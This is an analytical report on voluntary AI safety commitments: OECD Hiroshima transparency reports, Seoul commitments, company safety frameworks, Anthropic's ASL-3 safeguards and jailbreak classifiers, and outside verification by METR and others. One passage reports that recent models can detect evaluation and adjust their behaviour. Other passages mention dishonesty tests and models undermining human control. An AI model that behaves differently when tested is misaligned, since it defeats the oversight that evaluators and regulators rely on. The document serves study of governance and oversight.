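The question on information security is good for comparing developers because it has five specific parts. They cover how the organisation assesses cyber risk, how it protects model weights, how it manages vulnerabilities, how often it reviews its security, and whether it has a programme to detect insider threats.

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) covers all five. The company writes that it limits access to unreleased weights to people whose roles require it, that it has a dedicated insider-threat team, and that an independent party audits its security at least once a year. It reviews its controls "continuously and iteratively", and a committee of its board oversees the programme.

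Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers the same question in one sentence, referring the reader to two sections of the Transparency Hub, the company's website on its safety practices. Most of its other answers do the same, which partly explains the differences in length that Bogen and colleagues recorded: 10 pages for Anthropic, 30 for OpenAI and 60 for Microsoft. Anthropic may have published as much as OpenAI about its security, but a reader can't tell from the two reports.

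Neither answer appears to have added much to the public record. Anthropic's answer contains only the reference to its website. OpenAI lists six measures for protecting AI infrastructure and links to the blog post where it had already published them. Its statements about the insider-threat team and the annual audit have no such link, so they may have been new to some readers, but OpenAI does not name the auditor or say what the audits found.

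The same is largely true of the rest of the two reports. In one of its most precise passages, OpenAI writes that more than 100 outside red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, tested its GPT-4o model. It cites the model's system card, a document it publishes about a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic answers a few questions directly, writing, for example, that all staff learn about its safety framework when they join. This is useful, but it adds little to what the company had already published.

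According to Bogen and colleagues, smaller organisations tended to answer more directly because they had fewer documents to link to. The reports may therefore be most informative about companies whose systems pose the least severe risks.

Links also make it hard to track changes over time. Anthropic filed its report in April 2025, five months before Newsom signed California's SB 53. That report cites a hub whose *Voluntary Commitments* page now describes a framework for complying with the law. Readers who follow the references today will therefore find later text, which may differ from what Anthropic was telling the OECD when it filed.

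The same page makes it hard to attribute Anthropic's practices to any one code, because it lists the Hiroshima code, the Seoul commitments and a third pledge together as "related commitments" for its work on risk. The company has good reason to describe its practices once and reuse the description for each pledge. But if each code's supporters counted those practices as a success, they would be counting the same conduct three times.

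### The 2026 revision

The OECD released version 2.0 of the questionnaire on 28 May 2026, describing it as simpler, more structured and focused particularly on small and medium-sized businesses (OECD, 2026). Respondents now identify themselves as model developers, application developers or deployers, and the form marks which questions suit each role. Deployers and small firms had taken part in the first round, but the original questions suited them poorly. The OECD asked for reports by 1 September so that it could include them in its next analysis.

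The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* is simpler in some respects but not clearly shorter. It has about 30 numbered questions, many with several parts. The security question alone now has four lists of tick-boxes and a field for a written description. A company can tick boxes to say that it stores model weights in a secure environment, logs access to them and screens staff before hiring.

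If OpenAI and Anthropic had both filled in these lists in 2025, readers could have seen whether they claimed the same measures, but would have learned little about how well the companies carried them out. A company that logs every attempt to access its model weights and investigates the unusual ones would tick the same box as a company that keeps a log but never reads it. The OECD also lets respondents skip the security lists and describe their general approach under "Other".

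Some of the new questions are better than the old ones. Organisations must explain how they decide that a severe risk has become "unreasonable", a term the code does not define. Those without formal thresholds may describe their policies instead. Organisations must also explain who has authority to deploy a model and what evidence they need, and an outsider could compare this answer with what happens at the next release. A new question on AI agents lists several kinds of control and includes a "Not currently implemented" box, so a company can admit that it has none.

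Admitting more small firms and deployers makes averages across the register less informative. Suppose eight of ten model developers hire outside red teamers, but only one of ten deployers does. The overall share is 45%. If another 20 deployers join and two of them hire red teamers, the share falls to about 28%, even though no company has changed what it does. The OECD could avoid this in its next analysis by reporting each role separately.

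Reports within each role should become easier to compare, because respondents now choose from the same lists. But a large company can still tick all three roles and mix its answers. Opening reporting to more organisations also does little to fill the most important gaps, such as the lack of reports from Meta and xAI, though a report from RATP, which runs public transport in Paris, may help other transport operators.

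### Is transparency growing?

In September 2025 the OECD (2025) announced that it had found growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers. It went further in its summary of the paper, describing transparency as "becoming a norm, not an exception". The reports show that several leading developers were willing to answer a common set of questions in public, which they had not done through the OECD before. But the OECD had only one round of reports from 20 volunteers at the time, which is not enough to show a trend or establish what is normal in the industry.

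Sixteen organisations have now reported twice, so their answers can be compared across the two rounds. But the OECD changed the questionnaire between rounds, and a company that never mentioned staff screening in 2025 might tick the box for it in 2026 only because the form now lists it. The fairest test would use the questions that still require a written answer on the same subject, and would look for practices the company had not described anywhere before.

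Even if organisations gave better answers, those answers would still be unverified. The OECD warns readers that each organisation is solely responsible for the accuracy of its report. CAIDP, a civil-society group, welcomed the first reports as a step towards accountability but urged the G7 to turn the Hiroshima principles into enforceable law, arguing that voluntary commitments do not give people's rights enough legal protection.

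An unverified report can still be useful if it makes claims that could be shown to be false. For example, a former employee could contradict OpenAI's statement that an independent party audits its security every year. OpenAI's statement that it adapts its controls as AI becomes more capable would be much harder to disprove. A company worried about being caught in a false statement therefore has a reason to write vaguely, and the OECD's rules don't penalize vagueness.

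Ranking the reports would penalise vagueness, but the OECD found that participants strongly objected to the idea. They argued that it could also penalise honesty and discourage companies from taking part. A crude ranking might indeed place a company that admits a weakness below one that hides it. But if nobody compares the reports, a company with unusually strong practices gains little by describing them in detail. Some outside groups score companies' promises without the OECD's help. Bogen and colleagues suggest a more modest change, in which companies would say whether parts of the report had been independently audited, by whom, and what the auditors found.

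Several participants told the OECD that preparing their answers had clarified who was responsible for what and improved communication between technical, legal and executive teams. This is the best evidence that reporting changed anything inside companies, but it is also self-reported, and no participant is described as having delayed a model or added a test as a result. The benefit is still plausible, especially for a smaller organisation that had never had to write down who makes its decisions about AI risk.

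## The Seoul commitments and companies' own safety frameworks

Companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to decide in advance how much risk from a model would be too much, and to stop if they could not keep the risk below that level. This is harder than reporting on the Hiroshima code, where companies describe what they already do. Each company wrote its own rules for when the Seoul promise would apply, so the strength of the promise depends on those rules.

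### What the companies promised

Five of the commitments' eight numbered paragraphs are about managing risk. Besides setting thresholds, a company promises to assess severe risks before release and throughout a model's life, to explain how it will keep risk below the thresholds, and to keep improving its methods. The other three paragraphs cover giving staff the responsibility and resources for this work, telling the public how the work is going, and explaining how outsiders are involved, "if at all".

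A company can base a threshold on a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting where people use the model. The text in AGORA states that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", whichever basis the company chooses. Companies also agreed to explain how they chose their thresholds and to give specific examples of situations where a model would pose an intolerable risk.

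The Seoul commitments give companies considerable discretion. Each company judges for itself whether the remaining risk is low enough to proceed. It can withhold commercially sensitive information if the harm from publishing would be disproportionate to the public benefit, though it should still share more with its home government "as appropriate". Its approach "may evolve" provided that it explains the change publicly, so a company that weakens its framework and gives its reasons has not obviously broken the commitments.

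Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, welcomed the companies' promise to halt models that present extreme risks but said governments would have to back it with regulation, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

### The parts of a safety framework

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, proposed such frameworks in 2023 and has compared them since. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers the 12 that existed in December 2025.

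A framework starts with a list of risk domains. Most companies include biological weapons and cyberattacks, and many add AI that automates AI research. Meta covers only cybersecurity, chemical and biological risks. Google DeepMind also covers large-scale manipulation and models that could undermine human control.

For each domain, the company needs capability tests, such as exam questions or long practical tasks. Testers have to try hard to get the model to succeed, because a poor prompt can make a capable model look harmless. Seven of the 12 companies say they intend to do this.

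The company then compares the results with its thresholds. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it can give meaningful help to a novice with basic relevant training who wants to create a known biological threat. OpenAI must have safeguards before it releases such a model. At the "Critical" level, where a model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, even if it plans no release. Someone has to interpret the test scores, because they rarely show clearly which level a model has reached.

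Safeguards either stop users from misusing a model or stop thieves from stealing its weights. A company needs both, since a thief who runs a stolen copy can ignore the filters on the official product. All 12 frameworks include safeguards against misuse, and all but Naver's include measures to secure the weights.

Finally, the framework should name who decides whether a model has reached a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough, and state what the company will publish about those decisions. Companies are often vague about who decides. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that it was unclear who had the final say or a right of veto over steps such as pausing development.

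### Claude Opus 4 and biological weapons

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorts safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASL). The company released every model before Claude Opus 4 under ASL-2, and first used the stronger ASL-3 safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The policy requires ASL-3 once a model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

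The test results were mixed. One test had 33 questions about biological weapons, and Anthropic's threshold was beating human experts on more than 80% of them. Opus 4 beat the experts on 17, one fewer than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. A second test, on virology, was no longer useful because even Sonnet 3.7 had passed the experts' average score. On a long practical virology task, Opus 4 scored 0.83, against 0.55 for Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released alongside it. Anthropic also reports in the system card for the two models that several outside testers found Opus 4 qualitatively different from any model they had tested before.

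One internal team wrote a report on the results and another criticised it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then made the decision. They had not established that Opus 4 crossed the threshold, but they could not rule it out, so they applied ASL-3 as a precaution. A company that acted only on proof would have released Opus 4 under the old safeguards. Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2.

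Anthropic released Opus 4 with an extra layer of filtering. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes classifiers, separate language models that read Opus 4's inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of harmful answers as it writes them. Anthropic listed prohibited, borderline and clearly acceptable uses, generated examples of each with AI, and trained the classifiers to tell them apart. At launch, the classifiers covered only biological weapons. Vetted organisations with a legitimate need can get exemptions.

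The filters are mainly meant to stop "universal jailbreaks", prompting methods that reliably get past a model's defences and would let someone extract help over many exchanges. Anthropic also tested simple harmful requests. With the filters on, Opus 4 gave none of the harmful answers about biology that it had given without them. This is encouraging, but each test was a single question, so it is little evidence of how the filters would handle a patient attacker. Outside researchers Anthropic paid to look for jailbreaks found a few that might work, and the company reports it has identified fixes.

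Anthropic also added more than 100 security controls to protect model weights. An employee who wants access must now use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. The company also began to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If a model's weights filled one terabyte, a thief could copy them in a little over two hours at one gigabit per second, but would need about nine days at a hundredth of that speed, which would give the security team far longer to notice.

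Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard excludes state-sponsored groups that specifically target the company, and on 14 May 2025 Anthropic widened the exclusions. Until then, according to the version history that Anthropic (2026) maintains, the only insiders it explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated ones compromised by a state. The new wording also excludes "sophisticated insiders", the employees best placed to steal a model. Anthropic defines them as people who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights.

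Anthropic called this a minor revision, and AI companies may not yet be able to defend against such people. But Anthropic made the change eight days before it released Opus 4, the first model that had to meet the standard. A company that writes its own standard can always change it before having to meet it. Anthropic did publish the change, so outsiders could see it and object.

There is fairly good evidence that the framework influenced what Anthropic built. In October 2024 the company published a non-binding description of its plans for ASL-3, which included real-time classifiers, controlled exemptions for trusted users and a requirement that several people approve access to weights. All of these were in place seven months later. The Seoul commitments are a less likely cause, since the first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, was already organised around AI safety levels.

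### Who published a framework

The companies had until the AI summit in Paris, which opened on 10 February 2025, to publish their safety frameworks. By the end of that year, ten of the original 16 signatories and two of the four that joined later had a framework for severe risks.

| Status in December 2025, according to METR | Original signatories | Later signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework for severe risks | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
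| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung | |
| Published no framework | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |

IBM and Samsung, the two companies in the middle row, are borderline cases. According to METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on devices such as phones. METR includes neither in its count of 12.

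Sources disagree on whether Zhipu, now called Z.ai, has published a safety framework. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, recorded in November 2025 that it had, and that it was putting the framework into practice. METR lists the company as having published none, as do Stelling and colleagues. The institute draws partly on companies' answers to its own survey and may have accepted a document that the others did not consider a safety framework.

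Nearly all the progress came by the deadline. METR's *Common Elements* (2025), the March edition of its comparison, already lists the same 12 companies, although xAI's document was still a draft. Over the next nine months, xAI finished its framework, but METR added no companies to the list. After the summit, companies that had missed the deadline apparently felt little pressure to catch up.

Some companies published a document but did not keep the whole promise. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the original 16 signatories just after the summit and found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. Meta and xAI were among the ten, though both had published a document. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-minus, and six companies received an F.

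Companies have kept revising their frameworks. METR's *Published company policies* listed version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework in November 2026, five versions after the one in METR's December 2025 comparison.

### How much the frameworks differ

Of the 12 frameworks in METR's comparison, nine had capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight set conditions for halting its development. Only Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI set both kinds of conditions, and all six also had thresholds. So about a year and a half after the Seoul summit, six of the 20 signatories had put the central promise into their own frameworks. Two months later, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause when it rewrote its framework.

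Even a framework with every element can be too vague to hold a company to. In biology, Google DeepMind's threshold is a model that gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Two careful readers could disagree about whether a model had reached it. Amazon's threshold is more specific. The model must enable a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a weapon, and must give more help than an internet search or other public tools. OpenAI compares a model's help with that of the tools available in 2021, so the standard doesn't loosen as more capable models become common.

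xAI uses numbers. It will deploy a system only if the system answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal test of biology and chemistry. An outsider with access to the test could check this, but it measures how often the system refuses and not how much it could help someone who got past the refusals. For loss of control, xAI requires a model to be dishonest less than half the time on a test that puts it under pressure to lie. A model that lied in 49% of cases would pass. The rule is exact but may change nothing.

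Meta defines its thresholds by outcomes, such as the automated break-in of a well-protected corporate network. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) credits Meta with the only outcome-based thresholds but says the level at which it must act is too high. Meta's thresholds also depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario, so Meta could argue that its model did not meet that description if a rival's model already offered the same help. Its security measures extend only as far as is "commercially practicable", which leaves the company to decide how much security is practicable.

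Cohere concentrates on harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination, and rejects some risks that other companies track because it considers the research on them immature. This is defensible for a company that sells to businesses and does not train the most capable models, but the Seoul commitments call for thresholds for severe risks, and METR found none in Cohere's framework.

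Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the non-profit SaferAI, measured these differences by scoring each framework on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI scored 33% and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and seven scored zero on involving internal auditors.

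The low scores partly reflect the criteria, which Stelling and colleagues call aspirational. Even so, a company that adopted, for each criterion, the best practice found in any of the 12 frameworks would score 54%, three times the median, without having to invent anything. The ranking calls for some caution because SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%.

The scores also measure only what companies wrote. Google DeepMind scored 20%, just below Meta's 21%, partly because it used more phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". AI Lab Watch, which also considers other evidence of safety practice, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. A company can score well by promising tests that turn out to be poor, or score badly while doing more than it is willing to promise.

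### Whether Seoul was the cause

The Seoul commitments cannot be the reason Anthropic and OpenAI first wrote safety frameworks, because both did so in 2023, the year before governments announced the commitments. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the announcement, but it had probably agreed to the commitments by then. Magic published its framework in July 2024, about seven months before it signed the commitments.

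Imitation may explain some of the early frameworks. According to AI News' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports*, Anthropic believes its 2023 policy encouraged others. The company notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind introduced similar policies within months, and that some developers later adopted biological-risk classifiers like its own. The timing is consistent with this, but Anthropic has an interest in being seen as the leader, and METR was promoting the same idea to several companies at the time.

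The evidence that the commitments had an effect is much stronger for the companies that published later. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published their frameworks in the first ten days of February 2025. Four companies working to their own timetables would be unlikely to finish so close together, and just before a deadline they had all accepted. xAI published a draft, which also suggests that it wanted something to show in Paris.

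Most likely, the Seoul commitments determined when several companies published their safety frameworks and persuaded at least some of them to publish at all. The main alternative explanation is EU law, since the AI Act was going to require similar work from developers of the most capable models. Those duties did not begin until August 2025, so they do not explain why companies rushed to publish in February, though the law may still have made the work seem worth doing.

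Comparing signatories with other companies would provide weaker evidence. Twelve of the 20 signatories had published frameworks at the time of Stelling and colleagues' assessment, while Alibaba and DeepSeek, which did not sign, had published none. But companies already inclined to publish frameworks may have been more likely to sign. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) found that "a few motivated companies adopt stronger controls while others neglect basic safeguards", and concluded that voluntary pledges are inadequate.

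It is harder still to show that the commitments changed how companies build and release models. Opus 4 is a well-documented case of a framework affecting a product, but that framework predates the Seoul commitments. Better evidence would be a case in which a company wrote its first framework for the Paris deadline and later delayed or altered a model because of it. METR and SaferAI did not look for such cases, since both compared only the text of the frameworks.

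Companies have continued to expand their frameworks, and the law probably explains more of the recent changes. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. But it finds that the frameworks have "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and a clear decision-maker.

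### China's parallel commitments

Chinese developers have a voluntary code of their own. In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments drawn up by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry body with close ties to the Chinese government. They promised to set up risk management teams, red-team their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models and support safety research.

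Much of this overlaps with the Seoul commitments, which also cover red teaming, security and openness. The main difference is that the Chinese signatories did not promise to set thresholds for severe risks or to withhold a model that exceeded them. They also did not agree to publish a framework by a fixed date. Alibaba and DeepSeek therefore do not break the alliance's code by lacking a framework, but outsiders have less to check as a result.

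Little is publicly known about what the companies changed after signing. The Future of Life Institute gave DeepSeek a failing grade in its summer 2025 index, but the grade may reflect how little the company publishes as much as how it works. Binding rules also make it harder to isolate the code's effect. Since 2023 China has required providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering them to the public. A Chinese company that tests a chatbot before launch may therefore just be obeying the law. The official assessment focuses much more on prohibited content than on biological weapons or loss of control, so tests for those dangers would be better evidence that the alliance's code had an effect.

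## How outsiders check whether voluntary promises are kept

To check whether companies keep the promises in their safety frameworks, outsiders need evidence of what the companies actually do, and the companies control most of it. Outsiders have tried to get that evidence by reading what companies publish, listening to their staff, testing their models and, most recently, working inside one company.

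### Sixteen companies, eight promises

The fullest attempt to check a set of promises covers an American code that predates the Seoul commitments. In July 2023 the White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight voluntary commitments. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024.

The companies promised to red-team their models, share information about risks with governments and one another, protect model weights, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to develop watermarks or similar labels for AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, research risks to society, and use AI to address problems such as cancer and climate change. The commitments were meant to last until regulation covered the same issues.

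Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They took 30 excerpts from the commitments and turned each into a yes-or-no indicator. They then searched for documents each company had published by 31 December 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports. A company earned a point if its documents showed it did what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team settled any disagreements.

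OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, or 83%. Apple came last with 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average was 53.3%, which the abstract of the published version gives as 54%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (One passage in the paper gives 22.9%, but the companies' individual scores work out at 17%.)

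The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, while the eight that signed in September scored 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group scored higher because the commitments suited its business better. Scores within the July group support this explanation. Inflection scored 37%, below the average for the later group. The other six, which averaged 74%, all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models. Being a leading developer therefore seems to have mattered more than signing early, and much of the gap is probably a selection effect.

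### Scoring Anthropic on model weights

The commitment to protect model weights has three indicators. This is how Wang and colleagues scored Anthropic on them:

| Indicator | What Anthropic had published | Point |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity for model weights | It was introducing controls that require two people to approve an action, along with other security practices meant to protect weights | 1 |
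| A programme to detect insider threats | Its safety framework indicated that it had an insider risk programme | 1 |
| Access limited to staff who need it | Its framework described tools for managing access, but did not specifically state that they restricted access to weights | 0 |

Anthropic therefore scored two out of three, or 67%. OpenAI and Microsoft also scored 67%, but for a different pair of points: secure environments and limits on access. No company scored higher.

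Anthropic failed to earn one point because of a detail of wording. Its documents did not make clear that it used its tools for managing access on its most valuable files, though a company with such tools probably does. The point for insider threats was easier to earn because it required only evidence that a programme existed, regardless of how many people worked on it.

### Secrecy, neglect and easy points

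OpenAI scored zero for detecting insider threats, but a few months later it described a dedicated insider-threat team in its report to the OECD. OpenAI may have set up the team in the meantime, or it may already have had one without mentioning it in public, and the scoring method gives a zero in both cases.

A company can also score zero because a promise hardly applied to it. Several signatories do little or no model training of their own, so they have few weights to protect. The White House also limited most of its code to models more powerful than those already available. Wang and colleagues instead scored each company's flagship model, which was practical but did not always match the promise's scope.

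Points can also be misleading. Adobe earned one for reporting its model's capabilities, based on the press release that announced the model. All 16 companies earned a point for joining a forum on safety practices because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection groups, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

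Companies that made no audio or image models automatically received all four points for watermarking. This raised weak scores more than strong ones. If the scoring had left out watermarking for these companies, Anthropic's score would have fallen from 80% to 77% (20 out of 26 points) and Cohere's from 43% to 35%.

The commitments were vague enough that careful readers disagreed about whether companies had kept them. The two scorers initially gave the same answer in 76% of cases, but two people awarding points at random, at about the rate the companies earned them, would have agreed roughly half the time. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording, and they recommend that future codes specify what evidence would show that a company had kept each promise.

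They accept that a company could have kept a promise without publishing evidence, and that only the commitment on public reporting explicitly required publication. But they argue that disclosure is part of what the companies owe, because the companies made these promises in public, partly to earn the public's trust. They add that companies could disclose more without endangering security, since at least one company publicly met each indicator on model weights.

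This is a good argument for expecting companies to publish evidence. But a company may keep a promise without publishing evidence of it, so the scores are best read as a measure of disclosed compliance. They also can't show that the White House changed what companies did, because the researchers' search covered activity from the beginning of 2023, about six months before the first companies signed. A company could therefore earn points for something it did before signing.

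Wang and colleagues' scoring was still a tougher test than letting companies mark themselves, as they do in their reports to the OECD. Meta claimed that it shared information about risks by publishing documents about its models. The researchers gave those documents no credit under the commitment to share such information, because they counted only information that went beyond what was public. Salesforce claimed credit for paying outsiders who find security flaws, but got no point because it did not state that the scheme covered its AI systems.

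### Ratings that keep up with the companies

Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence at the end of 2024, before several companies had published a safety framework. Regular ratings can cover newer models and policies. For the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, for example, a panel of outside experts grades companies on public evidence and their survey answers. The survey can reveal practices that a company has never described elsewhere, but the institute has to rely on the company's word for them, and a company can decline to answer.

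Scores depend heavily on who sets the test. Wang and colleagues, who awarded points for meeting a minimum standard of public evidence, gave OpenAI 83%. Stelling and colleagues, whose criteria for safety frameworks were much more demanding, gave it 33%. Rankings are somewhat more stable. OpenAI and Anthropic took the top two places in both exercises, but Google was ten points ahead of Meta in the first and one point behind it in the second.

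Raters can also disagree about a single practice. In mid-2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who assessed companies for AI Lab Watch, pointed out that OpenAI's reward scheme for reporting flaws excluded problems with its models, according to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. Wang and colleagues, using evidence up to the end of that year, gave OpenAI full marks for such schemes. OpenAI may have improved its scheme, or the raters may have read the promise differently. Stein-Perlman thought the promise was worded so loosely that a scheme with large exclusions arguably complied.

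A poor rating has no direct consequence, but campaigners, journalists and investors can use it to put pressure on a company. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kogen of an older index, which scores technology and telecoms companies on users' rights. Kogen read internal documents from the organisation that runs the index, interviewed representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil-society groups, and found that the index had given social movements useful information. This is some evidence that ratings help people put pressure on companies, but it does not show that the companies then change.

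### What employees know

Employees can see whether a company's testing matches its description. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI all three points for red teaming. But a whistleblower said the company had "basically failed at the process" and told *The Washington Post* that it had planned the launch party for GPT-4o before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. According to Transformer's summary of the story, OpenAI rushed its internal tests into one week.

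Both accounts could be accurate. The White House code asked companies to test their models but set no minimum testing time, so OpenAI could have kept to the wording while testing badly. Wang and colleagues could not have considered the whistleblower's account because they had excluded leaks and press reports, so that each company would control its own score through what it published. This rule is fair to the companies, but it excludes the evidence most likely to embarrass them.

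Staff disclosures are too irregular to serve as the main check. An employee may see only part of a project, have a grievance or misjudge how much testing is enough. Others stay silent because they fear losing their jobs or being sued, so a lack of public complaints is weak evidence that a company is keeping its promises.

### Government tests before release

A government institute can test a model itself instead of relying on the company's description. In the White House study, only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government. Both had signed agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models for risk assessments.

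Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work. A minister told MPs on 3 December 2026 that the institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment", according to the written answer in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026). The answer does not list the models or the institute's findings.

Developers can refuse such tests. In *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, Ruberry (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. Three months later, the minister answered that the government's relationship with Anthropic was strong. Both can be true, because an institute that depends on goodwill has to stay on good terms even with a company that sometimes refuses its tests.

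Even with access to a model, outside testers may get unreliable results. Rost points out that recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour. A test of the finished model also reveals little about how the company made its decisions, such as whether managers ignored a warning from their own safety team. If the British institute finds a serious problem, it can tell the developer and ministers but has no power to stop the release.

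### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR has gone further than other outside groups in examining a company's internal evidence. Its recent work at Anthropic concerns how much AI is speeding up the company's own research, for which Anthropic's safety framework sets a threshold. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic reaches this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and AI could plausibly be the reason.

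Anthropic publishes risk reports that assess several dangers, including those from automated research. METR (2026) reviewed the February 2026 report and did not think it adequately supported its conclusion. One problem was its reliance on a survey about the use of Anthropic's models, which had too small a sample and poorly framed questions. METR could criticise the report's reasoning, but could not establish from that alone how fast Anthropic's research was moving.

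For the next report, in August, METR could compare the public version with a private one. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly but had not doubled its pace. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was a factor of just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

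According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". The public statement was true, since 1.97 is less than two, but the threshold was two, and readers needed to know that Anthropic thought it might already have passed it. People who read only the public version could not have noticed the difference in wording. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

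METR also made its own estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff held about 15 interviews and examined data on computing power, staff numbers, AI use and the test scores of unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if it were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

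Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably conclude that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old pace. Including the unreleased internal models makes a lasting acceleration look more likely. A rating based on public documents could not have produced this evidence, however well designed its indicators were.

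METR still depended on what Anthropic showed it. According to Brinsa, Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself. METR would have struggled to detect a deliberate omission, though nothing suggests that Anthropic made one.

### The missing evidence

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its conclusions but little of the evidence behind them. It states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the confidential details could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

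Those terms were better than the ones for a lighter review of another part of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it didn't and made no redactions. But if a company can veto reviews, the ones it allows may be more favorable than the ones it blocks, and readers can't tell how many were blocked.

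The redactions soon led to a dispute with the British Parliament. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full assessment. White refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, but accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work (White 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). Byrne replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne 2026, same title). Anthropic's worry about helping competitors is a reason not to publish the material, but a much weaker reason to keep it from a committee that would read it in private.

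### How independent the evaluators are

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include holding no equity in the company they evaluate and not depending on it financially. METR took no payment for the November assessment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

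In September, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was not a meaningful check, because it was too close to Anthropic, had too few staff and had no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with accounting, where such ties could disqualify an auditor.

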